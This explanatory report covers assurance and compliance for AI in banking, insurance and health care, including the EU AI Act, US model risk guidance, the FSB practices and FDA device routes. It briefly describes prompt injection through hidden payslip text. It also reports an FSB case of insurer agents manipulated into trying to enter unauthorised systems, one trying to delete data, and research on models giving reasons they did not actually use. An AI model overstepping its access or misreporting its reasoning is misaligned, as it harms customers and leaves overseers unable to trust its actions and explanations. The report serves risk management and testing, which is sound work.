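# Deploying High-Capability AI in Regulated Industries: Assurance, Compliance and the Claim That Safeguards Reduce Systemic Risk

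## What does it mean to assure an AI system, and what exactly is being claimed for safeguards?

AI assurance means gathering evidence about an AI system and using it to build an argument that gives people good grounds to trust the system to meet a stated requirement in a stated use. It matters most in regulated industries such as banking, health care, and power and water supply, where a firm typically needs a licence or approval to operate and a public supervisor can inspect, fine or stop it. Many of these firms now want to use high-capability AI, which means a general-purpose model at or near the frontier, or an agent built on one (a program in which the model plans and carries out a series of steps with software tools). Vendors, which develop these models or sell access to them, say their built-in protections help customers satisfy regulators. Some advocates add that AI with good safeguards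 makes failures across a whole sector less likely.

In much of the economy, the law controls risk mainly through liability. If a firm's product injures somebody, a court makes the firm pay. This works well when the victim can tell who caused the harm, money can repair it and the firm has the money. In regulated industries, at least one of these conditions tends to fail. Damages cannot help a patient who has died. An applicant refused a loan because of a faulty credit score may never learn that the score was faulty. A bank that collapses cannot compensate its own depositors, let alone the customers of other banks that fail as a result. Legislators have therefore given supervisors the power to ask for evidence before a firm relies on a risky product or method, and have kept liability for harm that still occurs.

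### A loan agent and its protections

A bank, for example, might build a loan-processing agent on a model it buys from a vendor. The agent reads the application and payslips, fetches the applicant's credit file, estimates whether the applicant can repay, recommends a decision and drafts the letter. The bank is the deployer, meaning it uses the system and answers to the regulator for it.

The vendor builds in safeguards by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for signs of abuse. The bank then adds its own controls. It might bar the agent from releasing money, test it on several thousand old applications, log every step, keep a manual procedure for when the model is unavailable, and have a loan officer review rejected applications.

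The two sets of protections overlap in places. An applicant could hide an instruction in white text on a payslip, directing the agent to report a higher income, an attack known as prompt injection. The vendor's training and filters may catch it, and so may the bank if it checks the stated income against a separate source. But if the agent underrates self-employed people, whose income arrives unevenly, no filter will flag the problem, because nothing in the exchange looks like abuse. The vendor supplies the same model to thousands of customers and has no reason to know the bank's lending policy, so only the bank's own testing is likely to find the fault.

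EU law already has one rule that built-in safeguards can satisfy more or less directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company whose system was not meant for this stays outside the ban if it has adequate measures that reliably prevent such output and corrects the misuse that people report. According to the recitals, those measures could include refusal training, prompt guardrails, content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. The safeguards closely match this rule because it forbids one kind of output and they block that output. Lending rules instead concern how well the agent judges applicants, and a model can judge applicants badly while refusing every dangerous request.

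### Assurance and compliance

For the loan agent, assurance would include error rates on past applications, a comparison of those rates between groups of applicants, a record of how the agent behaves when the credit bureau's service is down, and an argument connecting this evidence to the requirement that the bank lend soundly and fairly. Engineers in safety-critical fields call such an argument a safety case when it is written out step by step with evidence for each step. Banks emphasize validation, in which people independent of the developers check that a model is sound and performs as needed for its intended use.

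Compliance is the narrower question of whether the bank has met its legal and supervisory duties. Regulators write those duties partly to compel assurance, so the two usually go together, but a bank can have one without the other. It may hold excellent evidence that its agent works and still break the law because it failed to keep the required logs. It may also comply fully while using an agent that nobody has good grounds to trust, if the relevant duty has not yet taken effect or does not cover that kind of system. In that second case, a vendor could truthfully say that its safeguards "support compliance" while giving the bank's customers very little information about whether the agent can be trusted.

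### Why general-purpose models fit badly

The scoring models that banks have used for decades take a fixed set of fields, such as income, existing debts and missed payments, and return a number. A tester knows the full range of inputs and can compare the scores with records of who repaid. Product rules developed around products like these, with one purpose and bounded inputs. A general-purpose model accepts any text or document and can return any text or, inside an agent, take an action. Its behaviour changes with the wording of its instructions, the documents it reads and the tools it can use, and the vendor may replace it with another version within months. A good test result on summarising contracts is weak evidence that the model can assess borrowers well.

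This problem arises in the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, through the term "intended purpose". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions as amended, defines it as the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The Act defines a system's performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose", but it defines a general-purpose model by its competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. If the provider names no particular purpose, assessors cannot measure performance as the Act defines it.

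The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) offer a way to address this. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples and marketing suggest otherwise. This closes a loophole but does not solve the testing problem, because a company responsible for every foreseeable use still has to produce evidence for each one. The guidelines are a draft and are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

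The Act has no separate rules for agents. The European Commission thinks the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them, even though "agent" has no legal definition.

### What the EU AI Act demands

The Act applies to AI in banking, health care and essential services. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if the system is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. It also classifies stand-alone systems as high-risk if their use is listed in Annex III, which includes safety uses in critical infrastructure, scoring people's creditworthiness, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

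The loan agent falls under the last of these, at least for consumer loans and mortgages. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, places several related tasks outside the tier: explaining an application form, valuing collateral, and watching for signs of default after the bank has lent. A system that assesses only companies is also outside it. The bank cannot avoid the classification by splitting its agent into modules that look harmless, because the Commission's draft guidelines treat components that jointly influence a decision as one system. They apply this expressly to agents that work through linked actions. Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification either. The Commission reasons that human involvement does not alter what the system is for, and that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway.

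Most of the Act's duties fall on the "provider", a term that can mislead. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The vendor is the provider of the *model*, but a bank that builds a loan agent for its own use is, on a plain reading, the provider of the *system* as well as its deployer, so the bank must meet the requirements for high-risk systems. The same applies to a bank that uses a finished general-purpose assistant for credit decisions, because changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk makes the bank its provider.

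The Act does give the bank some claim on its supplier. Article 25, as amended in 2026 (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), requires a company whose model goes into a high-risk system to agree in writing what information, technical access and help it will give. Where a bank repurposes a finished system, the original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. A cautious vendor can therefore avoid any obligation to the bank under this provision by ruling out high-risk uses.

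Articles 9 to 15 contain the substance. The right-hand column below applies them to the loan agent by way of illustration.

| Article | What it demands | What this could mean for the loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | A documented process, running for the system's whole life, that finds risks and brings them down to an acceptable level | The bank fixes a maximum rate of wrongful refusals, then tests against it |
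| 10, data | Training, validation and testing data that meet quality criteria | Test files resemble the people who now apply |
| 11, technical documentation | A file that demonstrates compliance to the authorities | The file covers the bought model as well as the bank's own code |
| 12, record-keeping | Automatic logs | The bank can reconstruct what the agent read and recommended |
| 13, information for deployers | Clear instructions, including the system's limits | Loan officers know which cases the agent handles badly |
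| 14, human oversight | People who can understand, override and stop the system | An officer has the time and authority to reject a recommendation |
| 15, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | An appropriate level of each | Hidden text in a payslip does not change the result |

The European Commission's *Article 9*, in the consolidated text, organises the other requirements. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and revise the analysis as data come in from the field. It must design out risks where technically feasible, control those it cannot eliminate, and inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them. The provider must also test the system before launch against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The article gives no figures, so the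 provider picks thresholds that suit the system's purpose. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

The Act currently involves outside bodies in assessing stand-alone systems only when those systems are for biometrics, according to the recitals to the European Union's 2026 regulation. The bank would therefore assess its own loan agent, and public authorities could examine the result.

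These requirements are not yet binding. The Act originally applied them to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The stated reason is that the technical standards, the guidance and the national enforcement authorities were all late, which would have raised the cost of complying on the original dates. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the high-risk standards in May 2023, and that they missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

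The missing standards matter because a provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Without them, a bank has to decide for itself what level of accuracy is "appropriate" for a loan agent, and a vendor that advertises readiness for the high-risk rules has few benchmarks to measure itself against.

A grace period also exempts systems already in service when the rules start to apply, until their design changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 regardless. The recitals to the European Union's 2026 regulation apply this exemption to the type and model of a system, so if one copy is lawfully in service before the date, later copies of the same unchanged design are exempt too. A bank that launches its own loan agent in November 2027 could avoid duties that a rival must meet for a different but equally risky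 agent first launched in January 2028. Switching to a newer model would probably count as a significant change, and vendors release new models so often that few banks are likely to keep the exemption for long.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

In finance and in engineering for essential services, systemic risk is the risk that failures spread or coincide so widely that they disrupt a whole sector or service. The textbook case is a run on one bank that sets off runs on others. The risk comes from how firms are connected and how much they resemble each other. Concentration, the dependence of many firms on the same few suppliers, raises the risk because it can lead to common-cause failure, in which one fault brings down several supposedly separate systems at once.

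The AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean something else. Its systemic risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The drafters had in mind risks such as a model helping an amateur build a biological weapon. The model's developer is responsible for managing this risk, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) deals entirely with who inside that company should do it.

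The two kinds of systemic risk can overlap, for instance if criminals used a frontier model to attack a payment system, but each can also occur without the other. If a vendor's data centre fails and forty banks lose their loan agents on the same morning, that is systemic risk in the financial sense. The outage would be just as bad with a mediocre model, so it is hard to call it specific to high-impact capabilities.

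People easily switch between the meanings of "systemic risk" in an argument, often without intending to mislead. For example, a vendor tests a new model for its usefulness in cyberattacks, adds safeguards, and reports that it has reduced systemic risk. That may be true in the Act's sense. But a bank's risk committee, used to the financial sense, takes it to mean that adopting the model makes a banking crisis less likely, which the tests did not examine. The opposite confusion also occurs, when someone worried that every lender depends on one vendor learns that the Act includes duties on systemic risk and concludes that the law has dealt with the problem.

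The high-risk tier does not fill this gap. Article 9 covers only those risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or adequate technical information. A bank can make its own agent more accurate, but no change to the agent's design will alter the fact that competitors have bought the same model.

### The claim in three links

The case for safeguarded AI in regulated industries consists of three claims, each building on the one before. The first is that the safeguards work, meaning they stop what they are meant to stop in real use, even when someone is trying to get past them. The second is that working safeguards satisfy the rules, which requires that they stop the harms the rules address and that the bank can show its supervisor evidence of this. The third is that compliant deployments make the whole system safer, which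 requires that safety gains at individual firms add up.

Each link needs its own kind of evidence. A filter might catch nearly every hidden instruction in a payslip while the loan agent still underrates self-employed applicants. A hundred banks might each carefully validate a loan agent built on the same model and still turn down the same borrowers in the same week.

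## What must a bank or insurer show before it relies on an AI system?

Banks had to justify their models to supervisors long before anyone built an agent on a general-purpose model. The EU AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply to them until December 2027, but financial supervisors already have their own methods, the most developed of which is model risk management. It treats every model as a possible source of loss, because the model may be wrong or a banker may use a sound model for a purpose it was not designed for.

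In the US, model risk management took its modern form in SR 11-7, guidance issued in April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Fed numbers SR 26-2. The new text is shorter but keeps the basic steps.

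### The steps of model risk management

An ordinary credit scorecard estimates an applicant's chance of default from their income, debts and payment history. The bank starts by entering the scorecard in an inventory of the models it uses or is developing. The inventory helps the bank see which models could fail together. If the scorecard and the bank's forecast of loan losses both take incomes from the same faulty data feed, both will be wrong, and comparing them will not reveal the fault.

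The bank then rates the model's materiality, which depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much business depends on the output, and a bank can measure it by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose requires judgement, and the agencies generally regard a model as riskier if the bank uses it to meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks. A scorecard that decides mortgage applications would rate high, while a model that picks which customers receive a leaflet would rate low, and the bank might do little more than list and monitor it.

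Reviewers next examine conceptual soundness, meaning whether the model's design suits its purpose. They look at the choice of variables, the assumptions and the data. A scorecard built on ten years of rising house prices may fit its data very well but contain no information about how borrowers behave when prices fall. Where the theory behind a model is hard to evaluate, the agencies accept other evidence, such as measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models.

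Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. Suppose the scorecard gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, so the bank expects 200 defaults, but 320 occur. If defaults were independent of one another, the count would typically differ from 200 by only about 14 (the square root of 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), so chance would be a poor explanation. But a recession affects many borrowers at once, so the reviewers still have to work out whether the scorecard was wrong or the economy changed. They also see repayment records only for people who got loans, so they can't tell when an over-cautious scorecard has turned away applicants who would have repaid.

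An impressive figure can also be hard to interpret because the data needed to put it in context are missing. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, describes a regional bank that used machine learning to identify small businesses at risk of financial trouble. In 2022, the bank flagged more than 95% of the loans that went bad, at least three months before the borrowers struggled to pay. The case study doesn't report how many healthy businesses the bank also flagged, and a system that flagged every business would have scored 100%. According to the case study, early contact saved over 80% of the flagged borrowers from default, but without a comparison group, readers can't tell how many would have recovered anyway.

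The agencies call this kind of independent checking "effective challenge". It calls for reviewers with the expertise to find faults, the independence to stay objective and the standing to get the faults fixed. Validation generally comes before first use, but if the business need is urgent, a bank may start using the model earlier, with limits on its use or closer monitoring.

Monitoring continues after approval because customers, products and markets change. When performance drifts outside the range the bank has set, the bank can recalibrate the model, rebuild it or apply an overlay, which is an adjustment to the output.

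### What changed in April 2026

Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm memo, compares the 2011 guidance with the 2026 revision. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to review each model at least once a year, and boards or their delegates were to approve the model risk policies annually. The agencies also suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. The 2026 text has no fixed interval and no list of board duties, and it covers independence much more briefly.

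The definition of a model is also narrower, covering only a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It now excludes spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without using such theories. The 2011 definition lacked the word "complex" and included mathematical theories. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many or complex models may still need it.

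Bankers probably noticed the change in enforcement first. Failing to follow the new guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The 2011 guidance was also formally non-binding, but Sullivan & Cromwell note that its references to "supervisory expectations" left banks unsure how examiners would treat departures from it. A footnote in the new text preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor model risk management. An examiner who finds an unvalidated scorecard must therefore connect it to such a violation or practice before objecting.

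Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but conventional machine learning is still covered. If the loan agent reads a payslip and passes the income to a scorecard, the guidance covers the scorecard but not the agent. If the agent misreads $5,200 as $2,500, the scorecard will work as designed but use the wrong income. Validators would still have reason to check the agent's output, because the quality of a model's inputs is part of its risk, but they would get no advice on how to test the software that produces those inputs.

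The exclusion is defensible because outcomes analysis was designed for numbers that a bank can later compare with events, and a drafted letter or a chain of actions has no such number. Premature guidance might also have locked in poor testing methods. But the least familiar systems now have the least specific guidance, and *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, criticizes leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves.

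The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Nearly three months later, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and it does not appear to have been issued since. Even if issued, the request would only collect comments. The agencies issued a similar request in 2021, the FDIC's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and the guidance they produced five years later left out the newest kinds of AI.

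### What still binds a US bank

The guidance excludes generative AI, but the same footnote directs banks to use their general risk management and governance practices when choosing controls for excluded tools. *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in October that US and European banking regulators were scrutinising AI agents and banks' ability to recover from serious disruptions.

Federal law lets the agencies act against unsafe or unsound practices whatever technology is involved. That power mainly protects the bank's solvency, so it does more for depositors than for loan applicants. In October 2025, the OCC and FDIC proposed tying the definition of an unsafe or unsound practice more closely to material harm to a bank's financial condition. A loan agent that wrongly refused self-employed applicants would lose the bank some business but would hardly threaten its capital.

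When a bank buys a system, the three agencies' June 2023 joint guidance on third-party risk applies. It covers the whole relationship, from due diligence before signing to monitoring and an exit plan, and the bank remains responsible for whatever it outsources. SR 26-2 applies the principles of model risk management to vendor models even when the vendor keeps its code and data secret. The bank should understand the product's design, development data and performance, and have its own staff or outsiders validate the product. The 2011 guidance also called for contingency plans in case a vendor's model became unavailable, but Sullivan & Cromwell point out that SR 26-2 does not explicitly require them.

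Applicants get their most concrete protection from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. Lenders may not discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or age. A lender that refuses an applicant must also send an adverse-action notice, generally within 30 days, that gives the specific principal reasons or explains how to obtain them. Telling the applicant that they missed a qualifying score is not enough, and the rule has no exception for systems too complicated to explain. Federal law may require less statistical testing than before, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to end liability under the Act for policies that are neutral on their face but fall harder on a protected group.

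A language model makes the notice harder to get right because it can always produce a plausible reason, whether or not that reason is the true one. The Financial Stability Board cites research in which some models described one set of reasoning steps while apparently using another. If the agent's letter cites a short job history but something else drove the recommendation, the notice is wrong. A bank could avoid this by letting a conventional scorecard decide and taking the reasons from its inputs, while the agent only collects documents and drafts letters. The bank would then lose some of the benefits it bought the general-purpose model for.

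US insurers answer mainly to the states. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' joint body, adopted a model bulletin in December 2023, and about half the states had adopted it by 2025. Under the bulletin, regulators expect an insurer to keep a written programme for governing its AI, including due diligence on systems it buys, and to be ready to show them the records.

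The Treasury and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have added voluntary material. *AI Is Becoming a Bank Risk-Control Problem, Not Just a Tech Experiment* (Watson, 2026) reports that the Treasury released an AI risk management framework for financial firms in February 2026, adapted from NIST's general one, and that NIST began work on a version for critical infrastructure two months later. The newest is NIST's draft framework for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI systems, which was open for comment until 6 October. SR 26-2 lacks testing methods for generative AI, so this draft could become the most useful of the three to a bank's validators.

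### The Financial Stability Board's twelve practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) consulted on generative and agentic AI in June 2026 and published its final report on 15 October, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The practices in the report are for all types of financial institution, including insurers.

Practices 1 to 4 concern the whole organisation. The board and senior management align AI with the firm's strategy and risk appetite (1). The firm assigns clear responsibilities (2), brings AI into its risk management framework, including records of where it uses AI (3), and adapts its oversight as the technology changes (4).

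The other eight apply to particular uses. The firm assesses each use's materiality and risk (5), selects suitable technology (6), keeps its data fit for purpose (7), and understands how far it can explain the system, adding controls where it cannot (8). It also tests and monitors performance (9), arranges human oversight in proportion to the risk (10), and manages cyber risks (11) and its dependence on outside AI suppliers (12).

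Much of this is model risk management with a wider scope. The worked examples are more useful than the headings because they show how firms can test a system when there is no single right answer to compare with. One firm checks a document-summarising model by running the same query several times, hours or days apart, and having staff compare the text with the source. Another gives an agent simple operational tasks and has reviewers try to push it into forbidden actions, such as getting into financial accounts. The final report describes a large life insurer whose testers found that its agents could be manipulated into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. The insurer learned this before deployment, which is a fair argument for such testing, though it is little evidence of how common the problem is.

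The FSB calls the practices a menu, and smaller firms and lower-risk uses may need only some of them. They are not an international standard, and following them does not release a firm from local law. The law firm Orrick (2026), writing about the June version, noted that the FSB did not develop the practices to address risks related to frontier models, although some of them would help.

In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), Skadden, another law firm, expects the practices to influence supervisors even though they are voluntary, and advises firms to compare their governance against them. The Institute of International Finance, a trade group, called the draft's treatment of benefits and risks "fair and balanced" in its *Response to Consultation*. It also welcomed the recognition that avoiding AI can be risky, for instance if it leaves a bank worse at catching fraud.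 GFMA (2026), which represents large financial-market firms, wrote that its members appreciated the FSB's leadership. The final version added material on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers.

US regulators seem unlikely to make the practices mandatory soon. In July Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued that low-risk uses of AI should be regulated more lightly, as Campbell reported in *Bowman* (2026). Bowman also chairs the FSB committee responsible for supervisory cooperation, to which GFMA addressed its letter.

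### Britain, the EU and Singapore

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, defines a model more broadly than US guidance does. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, applies to banks that use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. Under the statement, a model's output may be qualitative or quantitative, so a language model's written credit assessment can count. US guidance excludes such an assessment both because it is not a quantitative estimate and because it is generative. The PRA also expects a named senior manager to be accountable for the bank's model risk framework. The statement does not apply to insurers, whose capital models come under separate rules.

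The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how British firms treat customers, has preferred to apply existing duties to AI. The main one is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October and updated on 1 December, collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement from the FCA's supervisory work and from schemes in which firms test AI with the regulator's support. These examples are not rules, but a firm that made a mistake the FCA had already described would find it harder to claim it was unaware of the problem.

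The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and insurers since January 2025 and works largely through contracts. Article 30 lists terms that a financial firm must include in its contract with any supplier of information technology services. The contract must describe the service and state where the supplier will provide it and process data. It must also protect the data, ensure the firm can recover it if the supplier fails, and oblige the supplier to help in an incident and cooperate with authorities. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also provide for precise performance targets, notice of developments that could materially affect the service, tested contingency plans, rights of access and audit, and a transition period on exit.

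These duties are binding, which makes DORA stronger than anything in SR 26-2. They mostly concern whether the service stays available and secure, so a vendor could accept every term and still supply a model that ranks borrowers badly.

Singapore has come closest to writing model risk management rules specifically for AI. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines for all financial institutions that expressly include generative AI and agents. Firms would identify and list their AI uses, then rate each by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. They would apply controls based on that rating throughout the system's life, covering areas such as data, fairness, testing and change management. The proposal included a one-year transition period.

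### The file for a credit agent

No regulator has published a complete checklist for the loan agent. The one below is reconstructed from the steps of model risk management, the FSB's practices and the lending rules. It is for a bank that builds its agent on a bought model, and it assumes that the agent gathers evidence and recommends a decision, which a loan officer then makes.

| Item in the file | What it should show | Who can supply it |
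|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which loans the agent handles, and what it may not do | Bank |
| Inventory entry | The agent, its tools, any scorecard it calls, and the exact model version | Bank |
| Materiality rating | How much lending passes through the agent, and the harm if it errs | Bank |
| Training data | What kinds of data went into the bought model, and the date at which they end | Vendor only |
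| Design and limitations | How the vendor built and adjusted the model, and where it knows the model fails | Vendor only |
| Vendor's test results | What the vendor tested, including resistance to hidden instructions, and the failure rates | Vendor only |
| Accuracy tests | Errors in reading documents and in recommendations on past applications | Bank |
| Group comparisons | Error and refusal rates for different groups of applicants | Bank |
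| Reasons for refusal | That the reasons in the letters match what drove the decisions | Bank |
| Attack and stability tests | Behaviour under hostile inputs and repeated runs | Bank |
| Data handling | Where applicants' data go, how long the vendor keeps them, and which subcontractors see them | Vendor only |
| Change notices | Warning before the vendor alters the model or its filters | Vendor only |
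| Vendor's continuity | Capacity, past outages and recovery tests | Vendor only |
| Fallback and exit | A manual procedure or second supplier that the bank has tried out | Bank |
| Validation and monitoring | The validators' report, performance limits, and a named owner | Bank |

A gap in the vendor's evidence can undermine the bank's. Suppose the bank tests the agent on loan applications from 2022, and one applicant worked for a retailer that collapsed in 2023. If the model's training data covers the collapse, the model may rate her as risky for that reason, and the test will then overstate how well the model can predict. To avoid this, the bank needs applications made after the training data ends, so it needs to get that date from the vendor. Even then, it takes a year or more to learn whether a borrower will repay, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model. This is another reason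 to leave the prediction to a scorecard and test the agent on tasks that staff can check the same day.

The bank is responsible for testing the agent on a large enough sample. Suppose it has files on 3,000 past borrowers who repaid, 300 of them self-employed, and the agent would have refused 8% of the self-employed and 5% of the rest. An ordinary significance test would miss that gap about half the time. With roughly 1,000 borrowers in each group, it would detect the gap about four times in five, so the bank should collect extra files on self-employed borrowers instead of drawing a random sample.

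The FSB's consultation report describes a similar real case. A medium-sized regional bank built an "AI Approver Assistant" that extracts figures from small businesses' documents and drafts the credit narrative. It cut the time for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes and matched manual review at spotting inconsistencies and possible fraud in every test case. Its accuracy in extracting financial data was "over 80%", so nearly one figure in five could be wrong. That may be fine for a draft that an approver checks line by line. A validator would still want to know how many test cases there were, and whether the errors were trivial or changed the applicant's apparent ability to repay.

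For the vendor's items, the FSB points to model cards (summaries of a model's data, uses and limitations), certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how a company manages AI, and disclosures legally required in some jurisdictions. It concedes that these tools are generally not tailored to finance and may not explain how to build a model safely into a bank's systems. DORA gives an EU bank stronger support on data handling and continuity. It helps less with change notices, because an update that changed which applicants the model favours without disrupting the service might not trigger the duty to notify.

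Banks in an FSB case study handle missing vendor information by asking for standard disclosures in proportion to the risk, adding contract clauses on change notification, and checking vendors' release notes for new AI features that nobody at the bank has approved. If the information is still inadequate, the FSB suggests more testing before launch, starting with low-risk uses, closer human oversight, or warranties and indemnities from the vendor. An indemnity would compensate the bank for a loss but would not make the agent more accurate. If no combination of controls brings the risk within the bank's limits, the FSB accepts that the bank may decide not to use the model.

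## What must a device maker or hospital show before AI is used on patients?

Bank supervisors hold a bank responsible for validating its models, including those it buys. US medical law puts more of the work on the manufacturer. If software counts as a medical device, its maker usually needs Food and Drug Administration (FDA) permission to sell it, and the hospital that buys it has few specific testing duties. If it is not a device, the FDA has no role and the hospital has to judge the product for itself.

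### When software is a medical device

Software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, whatever technology it uses. Congress narrowed this definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for legislators, the Act excludes software for hospital administration, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying certain data.

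The Act also excludes some clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals decide what to do. To be excluded, the software must work from medical information about the patient, without analysing scans or signals such as an electrocardiogram. It must advise a professional, not a patient, and let that professional independently review the basis for its advice. A program that lists three antibiotics for a patient's infection, with the lab results and guideline behind each, could qualify. It would count as a device if it read the patient's chest X-ray or texted its advice to the patient.

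The last condition is awkward to apply to language models because the reasons a model gives may not be the real ones, as with a bank's refusal letters. A doctor can still check the advice against the guideline. This protects the patient if the doctor has the time and expertise, which is less likely overnight in an emergency department.

The FDA updated its guidance on decision support in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one recommendation instead of a list of options was generally a device. The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that, under the guidance, the FDA still considers whether the software supports the professional's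 judgement or replaces it.

Many companies deliberately keep their AI products outside FDA regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by the trade publication MedTech Dive, said most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" by sticking to administrative work or established guidelines. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter products in 2024 that gives personalised wellness advice. The company said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA.

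### The routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Most Class I devices need no review before sale. The others usually go through one of three types of review.

| Route | When it applies | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Usually Class II, where a similar device is already on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the existing one, called the predicate. It has the same intended use, and technical differences raise no different questions of safety or effectiveness. Laboratory and software tests are often enough. |
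| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, but no suitable predicate | General rules, plus any special controls for the new type of device, give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. Makers often supply clinical data. |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | Class III | The device's own evidence, normally including clinical studies, gives reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. |

By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service. More than 96% of AI devices came through the 510(k) route, according to an American Hospital Association figure reported in the trade magazine 24x7. So when a salesperson tells a hospital that an AI product is "FDA-cleared", it usually has a 510(k) clearance, which means the FDA found it comparable to an older device. How reassuring this is depends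 on how good the evidence for the older device was and how much the new one differs from it.

Device law is also written for products that stay much the same after review, so a significant change normally requires a new submission. Since 2022, makers have been able to avoid some of these submissions with a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one and what result counts as a pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. This suits a company that retrains its own X-ray classifier every year on new images, but works less well for a product built on a language model bought from a vendor, because the maker cannot describe changes that the vendor has not yet announced.

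### What the FDA cleared when it cleared UpDoc

On 25 June 2026 the Californian company UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it described as the first medical software with patient-facing large language models. *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, a note by the law firm McGuireWoods, identifies the clearance as K253281, which the FDA had granted on 23 December 2025.

The product helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The company's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, describes how it works. A clinician enters a treatment plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for changing the dose and the target range for blood glucose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, doses taken and symptoms by typing them in, talking or chatting with the "UpDoc Agent", or using a connected meter. The software then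 calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules.

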